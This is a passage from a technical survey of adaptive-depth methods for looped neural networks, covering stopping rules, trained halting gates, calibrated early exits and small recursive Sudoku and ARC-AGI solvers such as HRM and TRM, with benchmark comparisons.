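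The paper checks quality with MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers on a ten-point scale. Huginn scored 5.66 with a fixed 32 steps, 5.69 with 64, and 5.56 with the KL rule. Each score has a standard error of about 0.39, so the difference is well within the noise, but the test could also miss a loss several times larger. On GSM8K, a version of the model with averaged weights scored 44.8% in one condition and 46% in the other. The paper is ambiguous about which score is for early exits, but the gap is only 1.2 points either way.

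### Simple rules against trained gates

Popescu and colleagues compared simple rules with trained gates. Their task, MANO, consists of arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. A small looped transformer reads the expression and gives the result after at most six steps. They trained one group of models with a PonderNet-style gate and another without a gate. In the group without a gate, the answer at every step contributed to the training loss, with fixed weights that favoured early steps (0.3 for the first, 0.21 for the second, and so on).

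With the margin rule, the models without a gate needed an average of 1.38 steps to reach 95% accuracy and 1.55 to reach 99%. The best models with a simple linear gate needed 2.80 steps to reach 95%, and those with a larger gate needed 3.58. Neither kind of gated model reached 99%.

Popescu and colleagues then froze some of the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on a model trained without a gate, though simple rules remained competitive. They brought no improvement on a model trained with one, so the weakness was in the intermediate answers that joint training had produced rather than in the gates.

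The choice of rule mattered a great deal, as the results for one of the models without a gate show:

| Stopping rule | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (always six steps) | 6.00 | 100.0% |
| Top probability | 1.26 | 100.0% |
| Margin | 1.26 | 100.0% |
| KL divergence | 2.32 | 99.9% |
| Change in hidden state | 5.80 | 99.5% |

The hidden state kept moving long after the answer was right, so the rule based on its movement saved almost no computation. The KL rule cannot stop before step 2, which accounts for much of the gap between it and the confidence rules. MANO suits confidence rules especially well because every expression has exactly one correct answer and this model always reaches it eventually. Ordinary text has many tokens with no single right answer, and on the Ouro language models neither the trained gate nor the simple rules are better in every case.

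### Solving for the end point directly

If a network's states settle anyway, one can drop the step count and look for the place where they settle. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) did this in *Deep Equilibrium Models*. Their networks define the output through a fixed point, a state h* that satisfies

h* = f(h*, x)

A general-purpose equation solver, Broyden's method, searches for this state. It uses its earlier attempts to estimate how the error responds to changes in the state, so it can take larger steps than repeated application of f. The solver stops when the residual ‖f(h, x) − h‖ falls below a tolerance ε, or when it reaches a limit on attempts. The residual is the distance that one more application of f would move the state, so this is the same as the first rule in this section, except that the network is now trained with the solver in place.

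Training needs only the end point. Differentiating the equation for h* with respect to the weights θ gives

dh*/dθ = (I − ∂f/∂h)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix and both derivatives are taken at h*. No intermediate state appears in the formula, so training does not have to store any, and Bai and colleagues reported memory savings of up to 88%. The price is that training never asks the states along the way to give good answers. With Broyden's method they are also the solver's trial points rather than successive outputs of the block, so there is little reason to expect readable intermediate answers.

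The tolerance bounds the distance to the fixed point only under an extra condition. Suppose that f brings any two states closer together by at least a factor L, which is less than 1. Such a function is a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point for each input. The distance from h to h* is at most the residual plus the distance from f(h, x) to h*, and the latter is at most L times the distance from h to h*. Rearranging gives

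‖h − h*‖ ≤ ε / (1 − L)

With a tolerance of 0.01, the state is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the fixed point if L is 0.9, but only within 1 if L is 0.99. For a transformer block, L is usually unknown and may exceed 1. The block may then have several fixed points or none, and the residual may be small even when the state is far from any fixed point.

Some designers restrict the block to make it more stable. *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts how an environment changes. Each update multiplies the old state by a diagonal matrix whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. This multiplication is a contraction, but the transformer layers that add to the result are not restricted this way, so the whole block may not be a contraction.

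An exact solution to the network's fixed-point equation can still be the wrong answer to the task. For example, the block f(h, x) = h/2 is a contraction with L = 0.5, and its only fixed point is zero, whatever the input, so a solver can meet any tolerance and still give no information about x. The tolerance limits the error in solving the equation, but only training can make its solution the right answer to the task.

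### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Early exits in ordinary layered networks led to a more direct way of controlling mistakes. In *BranchyNet* (2016), Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung attached extra classifiers to the middle layers of image-recognition networks. An image exited at the first classifier whose prediction had entropy below a threshold. The thresholds had to be tuned, and they didn't guarantee how much accuracy a user would lose.

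Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) added such a guarantee in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, or CALM. They trained a transformer to predict the next token from each layer of its decoder, the part that generates the text. They tried three signals for stopping: the gap between the two highest probabilities, the similarity of the hidden states in successive layers, and a small trained classifier. A separate calibration procedure set the threshold for each signal.

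The user of CALM first chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as how much the early-exit text differs from the text that the full model would write. The user also picks a tolerated average loss δ and a tolerated probability of error α. The procedure then runs the model on n calibration prompts, starting with the most cautious threshold. A threshold with average loss m on these prompts passes if m is below δ and

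exp(−2n(δ − m)²) ≤ α

The left-hand side is Hoeffding's upper bound on the probability of seeing an average loss as low as m if the true average were above δ. If the threshold passes, the procedure tries one that lets the network stop earlier, and it continues until a threshold fails, then keeps the last one that passed. With probability at least 1 − α over the choice of calibration prompts, the average loss on new prompts of the same kind is at most δ. Trying many thresholds does not weaken this guarantee, because their order is fixed in advance and testing ends at the first failure.

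For example, if δ is 0.10 and α is 0.05, a threshold passes with 1,000 calibration prompts if its average loss is at most 0.061. With 100 prompts, no threshold can pass, even if early exits never changed an output. Schuster and colleagues reported potential speedups of up to three times on three text-generation tasks.

### Does calibration carry over to iterated networks?

The same mathematics applies when the network exits after a step instead of a layer, because the guarantee does not depend on what happens inside the network. Any rule in this section can supply the signal. Calibration also covers the effect of one token's early exit on later tokens, because it scores the complete output. Calibration data would be easy to collect for a task like MANO. Popescu and colleagues chose their thresholds on 50,000 examples and measured accuracy on another 50,000, but they did not test for a guaranteed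 bound. With that many examples and α at 0.05, a measured loss of 0.4 percentage points would be enough to certify a true loss below one point.

Choosing the reference output is harder. An ordinary network has a natural full-depth output, but Huginn can run for 32 steps, 64 or more, with the maximum set by the user. A guarantee of agreement with the output at step 32 treats any mistakes in that output as correct. It would also count an exit at step 10 as a loss if the answer was right then but wrong by step 32. A second version of CALM avoids this problem by comparing both the early and full outputs with correct answers, but it needs labelled data.

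Both versions limit the average loss but not the loss on any single answer. An overseer worried about rare, serious mistakes would need a loss function that gives those mistakes enough weight and a set of calibration prompts large enough to include some of them.

The guarantee also no longer applies when the kind of prompt changes, so a threshold calibrated on short prompts would have no guarantee on long ones with worked examples. The number of steps Huginn needs can vary greatly with the prompt. On the ARC challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 steps when the prompt contained only the question, and after about 32 when it also contained 25 to 50 worked examples.

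## How do looped language models choose a depth for each token?

Ouro has both a trained gate and an adjustable threshold. Zhu and colleagues released it in two sizes, one with 24 layers (1.4 billion parameters) and one with 48 (2.6 billion). Each model runs its whole stack up to four times, and the gate determines how many of these steps a token can skip. They started training with eight steps, but the loss spiked, so they cut the number to four after the first three trillion tokens. They also made the larger model at that point, by duplicating the 24 layers. With all four steps, the smaller model matches an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model on most benchmarks.

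### From gate values to an exit

After each step, a linear layer and a sigmoid turn the token's hidden state into a halting value. These values define an exit distribution as in PonderNet, except that the fourth step takes all the remaining probability. If the first three gate values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the exit probabilities are

- p(1) = 0.2
- p(2) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- p(3) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24
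- p(4) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

The cumulative probabilities are 0.2, 0.6, 0.84 and 1. A token exits at the first step where the cumulative probability reaches the threshold, so it exits at step 2 if the threshold is 0.5 and at step 3 if the threshold is 0.7. The user can change the threshold without retraining the model.

A token's depth determines how much computation goes into predicting the token after it. In "a lack of funding", the depth at "lack" affects the prediction of "of", and the depth at "of" affects the prediction of "funding". A rare word can therefore need little computation if the word after it is obvious.

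### Training the gate with the model

During the first stage of training, every token runs through all the steps, and each step makes a prediction with its own loss ℓ(t). The objective for one token is

L = Σ p(t) × ℓ(t) − β × H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ p(t) log p(t) is the entropy of the exit distribution, which is largest when all steps are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.1 at first and later to 0.05.

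The entropy term is meant to prevent a collapse in which every token exits at the last step. Without it, training shifts exit probability towards later steps, because they usually predict a little better. Those steps then carry more weight in the loss and improve further, so training shifts still more probability to them.

For fixed losses, the exit distribution that minimises this objective has a simple form:

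p(t) ∝ exp(−ℓ(t) / β)

With β at 0.05, a step whose loss is 0.05 lower than another's gets 2.7 times its probability. If extra steps don't change a token's loss, each of the four steps gets 25%. The first step can get more than that only if some later step makes the prediction worse. With a threshold of 0.3, a gate at this optimum would therefore almost never stop a token at step 1, however easy the token is.

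The objective also doesn't penalize computation, as ACT's ponder cost does. It keeps the early steps in training but doesn't train the gate to favor them over later ones. Any saving in computation at this stage comes from the threshold the user picks.

### Training the gate on measured improvement

In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token they measure how much a step reduced the loss, then convert the reduction into a target probability of continuing:

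I(t) = max(0, ℓ(t−1) − ℓ(t))
w(t) = σ(50 × (I(t) − 0.005))

Training pushes the gate's probability of continuing, 1 − λ(t), towards w(t). The constant 0.005 is the threshold for taking another step: a loss reduction of that size gives a target of exactly 0.5. Such a reduction raises the probability of the right token by about half a percent of its value.

The target is close to 1 when a step clearly helps. A reduction of 0.1, for example, gives a target of 0.99. The formula does not allow a negative reduction, so even a token that has stopped improving gets a target of at least σ(−0.25), or about 0.44.

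The formula also bases the target at step t on the improvement that step t has just made, assuming that a useful step is likely to be followed by another. This works when gains shrink steadily. But if step 2 brings no improvement and step 3 would correct the answer, the gate learns to favour stopping at step 2.

### What the gate gained on MMLU

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of stopping the 1.4-billion-parameter model on MMLU. The static exits stop every input at the same step.

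| Stopping rule | Average steps | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 1 | 41.2% |
| Static | 2 | 60.4% |
| Static | 3 | 66.7% |
| Static | 4 | 67.5% |
| Gate after the first stage | 2.5 | about 64% |
| Gate after the second stage | 2.5 | 66% |

The fourth method stops when the hidden state changes by less than a threshold. It needs no training, yet it came within one or two points of the gate from the second stage at an average of between two and three steps.

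The figures in the table support a weaker conclusion than Zhu and colleagues' claim that even the first-stage gate substantially outperforms static exits. Stopping each question at step 2 or step 3 at random, with equal probability, would also average 2.5 steps and would score (60.4 + 66.7) / 2, or 63.6%. The first-stage gate is barely better than that. The second-stage gate scores about 2.4 points higher than random stopping, so its choices carry information about which questions need a third step. But stopping every question at step 3 is slightly more accurate than either gate, and uses half a step more on average.

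The gate looks better on GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found that Ouro did better with its gate than with a fixed depth at every average depth, and that a new gate that decides one step in advance did about as well.

Variable depth complicated the last phase of Ouro's training. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems it works through itself. The fast software that generates those answers is built to run the same sequence of operations for every token, so they first ran all four steps and then used the prediction from the step where the gate would have stopped. This brought no improvement. Training at a fixed four steps did not help either, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain after extensive fine-tuning.

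### Separating the path from the stopping rule

A gate can perform badly because it picks the wrong step or because the early hidden states don't yield a good answer. Popescu and colleagues separated these causes in July 2026 using their MANO models trained without a gate. These models get a stopping rule only after training, so the rule cannot affect the hidden states they learn to produce.

The fixed weights on each step's loss mattered a great deal. With equal weights on all six steps, the margin rule never reached 99% accuracy and needed 2.19 steps on average to reach 95%, compared with 1.38 when the first step had 30% of the weight. With 50 or 70% of the weight on the first step, the later states got so little training that extra steps stopped helping.

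The models' predictions reflected how hard each expression was, even though training didn't label expressions as hard or easy. At each step, Popescu and colleagues ranked expressions by their number of operations and by the entropy of the prediction. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.98 for the best weighting, where 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing entropy with the change in predictions between steps gave 0.87, and replacing it with the movement of the hidden state gave 0.69, which may explain why rules based on hidden-state movement did poorly on this task. The ordering persisted on expressions with more than ten operations, the maximum in training, where the models were less accurate but also stayed uncertain for longer.

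The gates also learned to give harder expressions more exit probability at later steps. However, when Popescu and colleagues forced these models to answer at each step, the states that the gates selected were often not accurate enough.

The gap was much smaller on the second task, computing the parity of bit strings up to 40 bits long. With equal weights, a confidence rule reached 99.6% accuracy at 1.30 steps, and a model with a linear gate reached the same accuracy at 1.77 steps. So the damage from training a gate jointly with the model seems to depend on the task.

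### Simple rules on Ouro

Popescu and colleagues could not retrain Ouro, so they replaced its gate with a simple rule. They tested both sizes of the model on six benchmarks, using separate validation questions to choose the rule and its threshold. The table shows results for two of the benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Trained gate | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | MMLU | 67.6% at 3.75 steps | 67.3% at 3.86 steps |
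| 1.4 billion | HellaSwag | 72.8% at 3.94 steps | 72.9% at 3.13 steps |
| 2.6 billion | MMLU | 74.4% at 3.33 steps | 74.7% at 3.30 steps |
| 2.6 billion | HellaSwag | 77.5% at 2.93 steps | 77.6% at 3.69 steps |

The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, used fewer steps in seven, and did both in three. Most differences in accuracy are below one point and come from single runs, so the results do not clearly favor either method.

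The draw still counts somewhat against the gate, since Zhu and colleagues trained it specifically to choose a depth. But five different simple rules were each best on at least one combination, including a rule that stops when two successive states point in nearly the same direction. Finding the right rule requires labelled questions from each task, while the gate needs only a threshold.

### Why most Ouro tokens stop at the same step

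A gate can do well on average without adapting much to individual tokens. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, from October 2026, found that nearly all of Ouro's tokens exited at step 2 or step 3, depending on the threshold, and almost none at step 1. Consecutive tokens usually exited at the same step and hardly ever differed by two or more steps. At a threshold of 0.3, about 80% of the tokens generated by the reasoning versions of Ouro exited at step 2.

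The paper attributes this to the entropy term, which applies to each token separately and pushes its exit distribution towards 25% per step. Easy and hard tokens therefore end up with similar distributions, and a given threshold stops most of them at the same step. If the probabilities were exactly equal, any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5 would stop every token after two steps.

The proposed fix applies the penalty to the average exit distribution of a training batch:

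penalty = β × KL(p̄ ‖ g)

Here p̄ is the average of the exit distributions of all tokens in the batch, and g is the chosen prior. Suppose the batch has four tokens, and each exits with certainty at a different one of four possible steps. Under the old penalty with a uniform prior, each token's divergence is log 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value. Under the new penalty the divergence is zero, because the average distribution is uniform. The gate can now concentrate each token's exit probability on one step, as long as the batch uses all the depths.

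The paper tests this on small versions of Ouro with 160 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. In sample texts, the share of neighbouring tokens whose depths differed by at least two steps rose from 0.2% to 19.2% with one prior, from 2.5% to 20.9% with another, and from 1.9% to 13.2% with a uniform one. In a passage on food safety, the new model took one step at "lack", "part" and "Department", where the next word, "of", is easy to guess. It took all four steps at most commas, where the next word is hard to guess. This is how a gate should behave, though a few sample passages are weak evidence.

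These small models also showed that applying the penalty too early can do harm. With β at 0.1 from the beginning, as in Ouro's training, the model did all its work in the first step and left the state nearly unchanged in the other three. Starting β at zero and raising it slowly to 0.05 avoided this. Nobody has yet tried this fix on a model of Ouro's size.

### Letting tokens stop without losing their attention entries

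Ouro's released code runs every step for every token, so every token has all the attention entries that later tokens need. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* lets tokens stop early and replaces the missing entries with the deepest ones available, as Huginn does. The paper calls this method Ragged KV.

This method worked on Ouro even though the model had not been trained with it. The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.4-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks where it writes out its answers. In the rows with the gate, the prompt went through all four steps and only the generated tokens could stop early.

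| Depth | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 | 35.8% |
| Gate, threshold 0.3 | 2.39 | 59.5% |
| Fixed | 3 | 60.5% |
| Gate, threshold 0.5 | 3.05 | 62.9% |
| Fixed | 4 | 64.2% |

The accuracy gain from 35.8% to 59.5% is large for an extra 0.4 steps per generated token. Running the prompt at full depth could explain part of it, but accuracy was still 58.0% when prompt tokens could stop early too, at 2.63 steps on average. So the few tokens that Ouro's gate sends deeper seem to matter a lot. The paper doesn't establish whether the gate picks the right tokens or whether sending a random minority deeper would work nearly as well. It reports reductions of up to 30% in computation and memory, with about the same accuracy as at full depth.

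The small models with the new penalty did worse at first, because neighbouring tokens stopped at very different depths and more attention entries came from the wrong loop step. Alternating ordinary training steps with training steps that use Ragged KV fixed this. The models then predicted text better with early exits than with all four loop steps.

### Routing a fixed share of tokens

A gate decides about each token independently, so the total computation depends on how many tokens it lets through. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, fixed the total in advance and made tokens compete for it. Before each step, a small router gives every remaining token a score g. The tokens with the highest scores go through the shared block, and the rest keep their current state:

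h(t+1) = h(t) + g × f(h(t)) for selected tokens
h(t+1) = h(t) for all others

A token that drops out cannot return. In a model with three steps, all tokens take the first, two thirds take the second and one third take the third, for an average of two steps per token. Because the router's score multiplies the block's output, ordinary gradient descent on the prediction loss can train the router.

During training, the router makes each token compete with the whole passage, including later tokens that do not exist yet when the model generates text. To solve this, Bae and colleagues added a loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens towards 1 and those of the others towards 0. The model can then judge each token by its own score, and in their tests the scores of the two groups separated almost perfectly.

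An alternative router reads each token once at the start and assigns its full number of steps. This avoids the problem with later tokens, but it tends to send too many tokens to the same depth and needs an additional loss to spread them out. It also sets the depth before any step has run, without information about how the prediction develops. With three steps and equal training compute, it averaged 40.0% on six benchmarks, against 42.6% for the router that decides again before each step.

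The clearest test of routing compares two three-step models with 118 million parameters, excluding embeddings, trained on the same 20 billion tokens. The model that ran every token through all three steps averaged 41.5%. The model with routing averaged 41.8% and used a third less compute in training. In another comparison, a two-step model with routing scored 43.1%, against 42.3% for an ordinary model with nearly twice as many parameters and the same training compute. The model with routing was trained on more text because it used less compute per token.

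These figures don't show whether the router sends the right tokens deeper or just skips some computation. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) examined this more directly, using a separate gate for each step. At equal compute, its learned exits performed better than a fixed rule for cutting steps, and the gates gave more steps to tokens that the model predicted badly. The method saved only about 10% of the computation.

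Bae and colleagues argue from an example that words with more important meanings get more depth. Their model used three steps for "People" and "Drugs", but it also used two for "and", a dash and a line break, and only one for most words of middling importance. The pattern is therefore less tidy than they suggest. Since the model uses a token's steps to predict the next token, the token's own meaning may be the wrong thing to look at.

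### Training short runs to be useful

All these methods need a model that can give a sensible answer after only a few steps. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* tested Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a capable open model that was not trained to do this. It always runs its layers twice and has no early exits. When it was stopped after one step, its text degenerated and its scores fell to zero.

Ouro's training scores the output of every step, and the model reaches 41% on MMLU with only one step. One step works much less well for long answers, where errors in early tokens affect everything that follows. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, the smaller reasoning version of Ouro solves 71.6% with four steps, 59.7% with two, and 2.2% with one.

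*LoopFormer* (Jeddi, Ciccone and Taati, 2026) instead gives the model information about the length of the run. It treats a run as an interval from time 0 to time 1, which might be divided into eight steps of an eighth each or two steps of a half each. At every step, the block receives the current time t and the step size Δt. Small networks turn these two numbers into factors that scale the block's normalisation and the updates it adds to the hidden state, so the same weights can make a large change in one step and a small one in another.

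Each training batch goes through two runs, a full one and a shorter one with a random number of steps of random sizes. The loss is

L = L(full) + 0.1 × L(short) + 0.1 × ‖h(full) − h(short)‖²

The first two terms score the predictions at the end of each run. The third pulls the final state of the short run towards that of the full run, which serves as a fixed target. The short run averages half as many steps as the full run, so training takes about one and a half times as many steps as it would with the full run alone.

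Jeddi and colleagues tested a three-layer block that runs up to eight times. They compared it with a simpler looped model with early exits, and with ordinary models that have as many layers as the looped models run, counting repeats. Each cell gives perplexity on a large text collection (lower is better) and average accuracy on ten reasoning benchmarks.

| Steps | Ordinary model | Simple looped model | LoopFormer |
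|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.49 / 45.3% | 11.60 / 42.9% | 10.28 / 44.8% |
| 4 | 9.98 / 44.9% | 11.66 / 42.6% | 11.12 / 43.7% |
| 2 | 11.13 / 42.7% | 12.61 / 41.0% | 14.30 / 40.4% |

The simple looped model performs almost as well with four steps as with eight, but only because its hidden states barely change over the last four. LoopFormer makes better use of the later steps and outperforms the simple model at both eight and four steps. At two steps, the simple model does better on both measures, and LoopFormer's results are the weakest in the table.

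The step sizes also matter. Jeddi and colleagues tried all 35 ways to divide eight units of time into four steps. Perplexity differed by about 1.4 between the best and the worst, even though all the runs used the same amount of computation. The best divisions took large steps first and small ones at the end.

LoopFormer leaves the choice of depth to the user, who sets one number of steps for the whole text. The model needs that number before it starts because it determines the size of the first step. Training never scores predictions from a state partway through the run, so stopping there and reading out an answer would use the model in a way it wasn't trained for. The model could in principle finish early by covering the remaining time in one large step, but taking the larger steps first worked best.

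## How do small puzzle-solving networks revise an explicit answer?

Small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles or mazes can change any cell of the grid in each round, unlike Ouro, which predicts one token at a time. People can follow the successive grids without special tools, so these networks look like the easiest case for reading an iterated computation. Two models from 2025 established the design.

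### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a network from two transformer modules that run at different rates, an arrangement inspired by the brain. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) keeps a fast state zL and a slow state zH. In each cycle, one module updates the fast state T times, and then the other updates the slow state once:

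zL ← fL(zL, zH, x), T times
zH ← fH(zH, zL), once

The readout produces the grid from the slow state alone. In the benchmark runs, T is 2 and each segment has two cycles, which takes six module calls. Each module has four layers, so a full run of 16 segments passes through 384 layers.

Wang and colleagues gave HRM a slow module and a fast one because an ordinary recurrent network tends to settle early, after which more steps change little. Each change in the slow module's state gives the fast module a new problem, and the fast module's state starts changing again.

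After every segment, training compares all cells of the grid with the correct solution, adjusts the weights, and passes both states to the next segment as fixed numbers, so no gradient flows back into earlier segments. Within a segment, the gradient covers only the last update of each module, which saves memory. This one-step gradient comes from the formula for deep equilibrium models, with I in place of the matrix (I − ∂f/∂h)⁻¹, and it assumes that the states have settled at a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM runs too few updates for this to be likely.

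A small halting head reads the slow state and estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. It learns through Q-learning, a method for estimating how much reward an action will eventually bring. The targets are

- stop: 1 if every cell is right, otherwise 0
- continue: the larger of the two values estimated after the next segment

If the head gives 0.3 to stopping and 0.8 to continuing, the network runs another segment. During training, the network must run for a random minimum number of segments on some puzzles, so that the head also learns from longer runs. The reward does not shrink with time, so if the grid is right and will stay right, both targets are 1, and when the network stops depends on small estimation errors.

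### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the biological account and treated the slow state as the current answer, y, and the fast state as scratch space, z. In the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network f updates both:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times
y ← f(y + z), once

Only the updates of z include the puzzle x, and this difference is enough for one network to update both z and the answer. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, the single network scored 87.4%, compared with 82.4% for two separate networks.

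Each segment runs the cycle three times, so over 16 segments the model revises y 48 times and z 288 times. The gradient covers the whole last cycle in each segment, which made the largest difference in Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests. With HRM's one-step gradient, TRM's accuracy fell to 56.5%, close to HRM's 55.0%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the model needs both states. Without y, it would have to store the answer in z, and without z, it would have no record of how it reached the answer. A version with a single state scored 71.9%, and one that split z into several parts scored 77.6%.

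A later result weakens this argument. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, built STRM, a version of TRM with one state. Each channel of the state averages the network's outputs over a different number of updates, and the readout uses only the slower half of the channels. At its best checkpoint, STRM scored 92.1% on Sudoku-Extreme, against 88.3% for TRM under matched training. Letting the readout use all channels lowered STRM's final accuracy from 91.2% to 86.9%, and removing the averaging lowered it to 55.0%. So the model does not need a separate y, but it still benefits from fast-changing channels that the readout does not use.

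### Halting in training, full runs at test time

TRM's halting head is trained to predict whether the whole grid is right, and it outputs a single number, q. Training moves on to another puzzle when q is above zero, which corresponds to an estimated probability above 50%. Unlike HRM's rule, this one doesn't need a second forward pass to estimate the value of continuing. Accuracy was about the same with either rule (86.1% with HRM's and 87.4% with TRM's).

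The simpler rule uses only the head's estimate of whether the answer is right, and does not estimate whether more computation would help. If the head's estimates are accurate, the network therefore runs to the limit on any puzzle it cannot solve.

In both models, early halting is mainly useful during training. HRM used fewer than two segments per Sudoku-Extreme training example on average, which left time for more examples. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed halting from TRM's training, accuracy on new puzzles dropped significantly, perhaps because the network trained too long on each example.

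HRM and TRM both run all 16 segments at test time. Wang and colleagues present halting as a way to save computation, and in an experiment with a much larger Sudoku training set, their halting model used far fewer segments than a fixed run at similar accuracy. But Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that HRM halts early only in training, and ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, describes the released implementation the same way. Glass and colleagues also ran every segment when they tested TRM. The main benchmark scores therefore come from runs without early exits.

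Some later puzzle solvers do stop at test time. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) describes one, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, which halts when its state settles.

### One puzzle, grid by grid

Jolicoeur-Martineau printed one Sudoku-Extreme puzzle with both states decoded through the readout. These are the top rows, with dots for blank cells:

| Grid | Top row |
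|---|---|
| Puzzle | · · · · · · 8 3 1 |
| Correct solution | 5 2 6 7 9 4 8 3 1 |
| Decoded y | 5 2 6 7 9 4 8 3 1 |
| Decoded z | 5 · 5 4 9 4 · 6 3 |

The row from y is right. The row from z repeats two digits, leaves two cells blank and reproduces none of the puzzle's three given digits.

Training never scored the readout on z, so z may still hold a lot of information about the grid. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on both of HRM's states. From either state, a probe could detect whether a cell broke the row rule with about 88% accuracy, and whether its digit was right with about 83%. Erasing the directions the probes relied on changed the output no more than erasing random ones, so HRM may not use this information in the form the probes found.

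The readout can also decode the answer after each revision. Wang and colleagues published these answers as a sequence of frames for a Sudoku, with the given digits in bold, cells that break a rule in red and newly changed cells in grey, so a reader can follow how the grid fills and which cells settle. However, they applied the slow module one extra time before decoding each frame. Some frames therefore show what the answer would have been if the slow module had updated at that moment, rather than an answer the network reached.

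In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) gave HRM a Sudoku that was complete except for one row. Each missing digit follows from its column, which already contains the other eight. The decoded grid was correct after the first and second segments, but the network kept changing its state, and the later grids were wrong. The grids show when the answer went wrong, but the reason lies in the network's states between them.

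HRM kept its answer stable on only about 75% of easy puzzles, and it sometimes failed throughout a run on a puzzle with one cell missing. Ren and Liu attribute this to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles and so gave the network little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. When they added a copy of each training puzzle with some of its blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

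### The scores and where they stand now

Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles. A good conventional solver has to backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle. The task in Maze-Hard is to find the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze. On both benchmarks, a solution counts only if every cell is right. The ARC-AGI scores come from the public evaluation tasks, with two attempts at each.

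| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, June 2025 | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM, October 2025 | 5–7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM, November 2026 | 5–7 million | 92.1% | 94.2% | 50.0% | 8.3% |

TRM's row combines results from two versions. The version that scored 87.4% on Sudoku replaces attention with a simpler layer and solves no mazes. The version with attention scored 74.7% on Sudoku. The Sudoku result also depends on when training stops. In two runs by Glass and colleagues, TRM averaged 88.3% at its best checkpoint and 77.3% at the end of training.

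Most of the apparent progress on mazes comes from better data. TRM's code enlarged the training set by rotating and mirroring each maze together with its path. A maze can have several equally short paths, so a rotated path may not be the one marked correct in the test set. After Glass and colleagues recomputed the paths, TRM scored 94.5%, about the same as STRM.

Other small networks have scored higher. Glass and colleagues cite a diffusion-based solver from 2026 that reached 99.90% on Sudoku-Extreme. InfiLoop, a 7-million-parameter model from Li, Muhtar and colleagues' *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), scored 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

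Wang and colleagues drew attention in 2025 when their model beat large language models such as o3-mini-high on ARC-AGI, but that comparison is out of date. Jolicoeur-Martineau's table already included a system built on Grok 4 that scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and an undated online book, *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, puts frontier language models at 70 to 80%.

### Which parts of HRM produced its gains

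ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested HRM on hidden tasks. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which it did not consider meaningful progress. ARC Prize reports that the winning entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

The team then changed one part of HRM at a time and measured the effect on the public tasks. The hierarchy contributed little. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by at most about five points, and HRM's greater use of computation may explain part of that gap.

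Repeating the segments mattered much more. Going from one segment to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. But most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 segments and tested with one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Running more segments at test time added less. Training the model to improve unfinished answers seems to have improved its first answer, so the revisions a reader can watch may contribute little to a good final grid.

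The team also found that HRM learned most of what it needed from the tasks it was tested on. Each ARC-AGI task comes with a few worked examples that can be used for training. When the team trained HRM only on the examples from the evaluation tasks, leaving out 560 other tasks, accuracy fell from 41% to 31%.

At test time, the network gets the new input and a code that identifies the task, but not those examples. It must have learned during training which transformation belongs to that code. TRM depends on the code too, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy fell to zero when the code was blank or random. The network therefore learns the rule of an ARC-AGI task during training, and the successive grids can at most show it applying that rule.

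HRM and TRM also use voting to choose their final answers on ARC-AGI. They solve up to 1,000 rotated, mirrored or recoloured versions of each input and submit the most common results, so one sequence of grids records just one of the votes. For TRM, voting added 10.75 points over a single pass.

### Reasoning or guessing?

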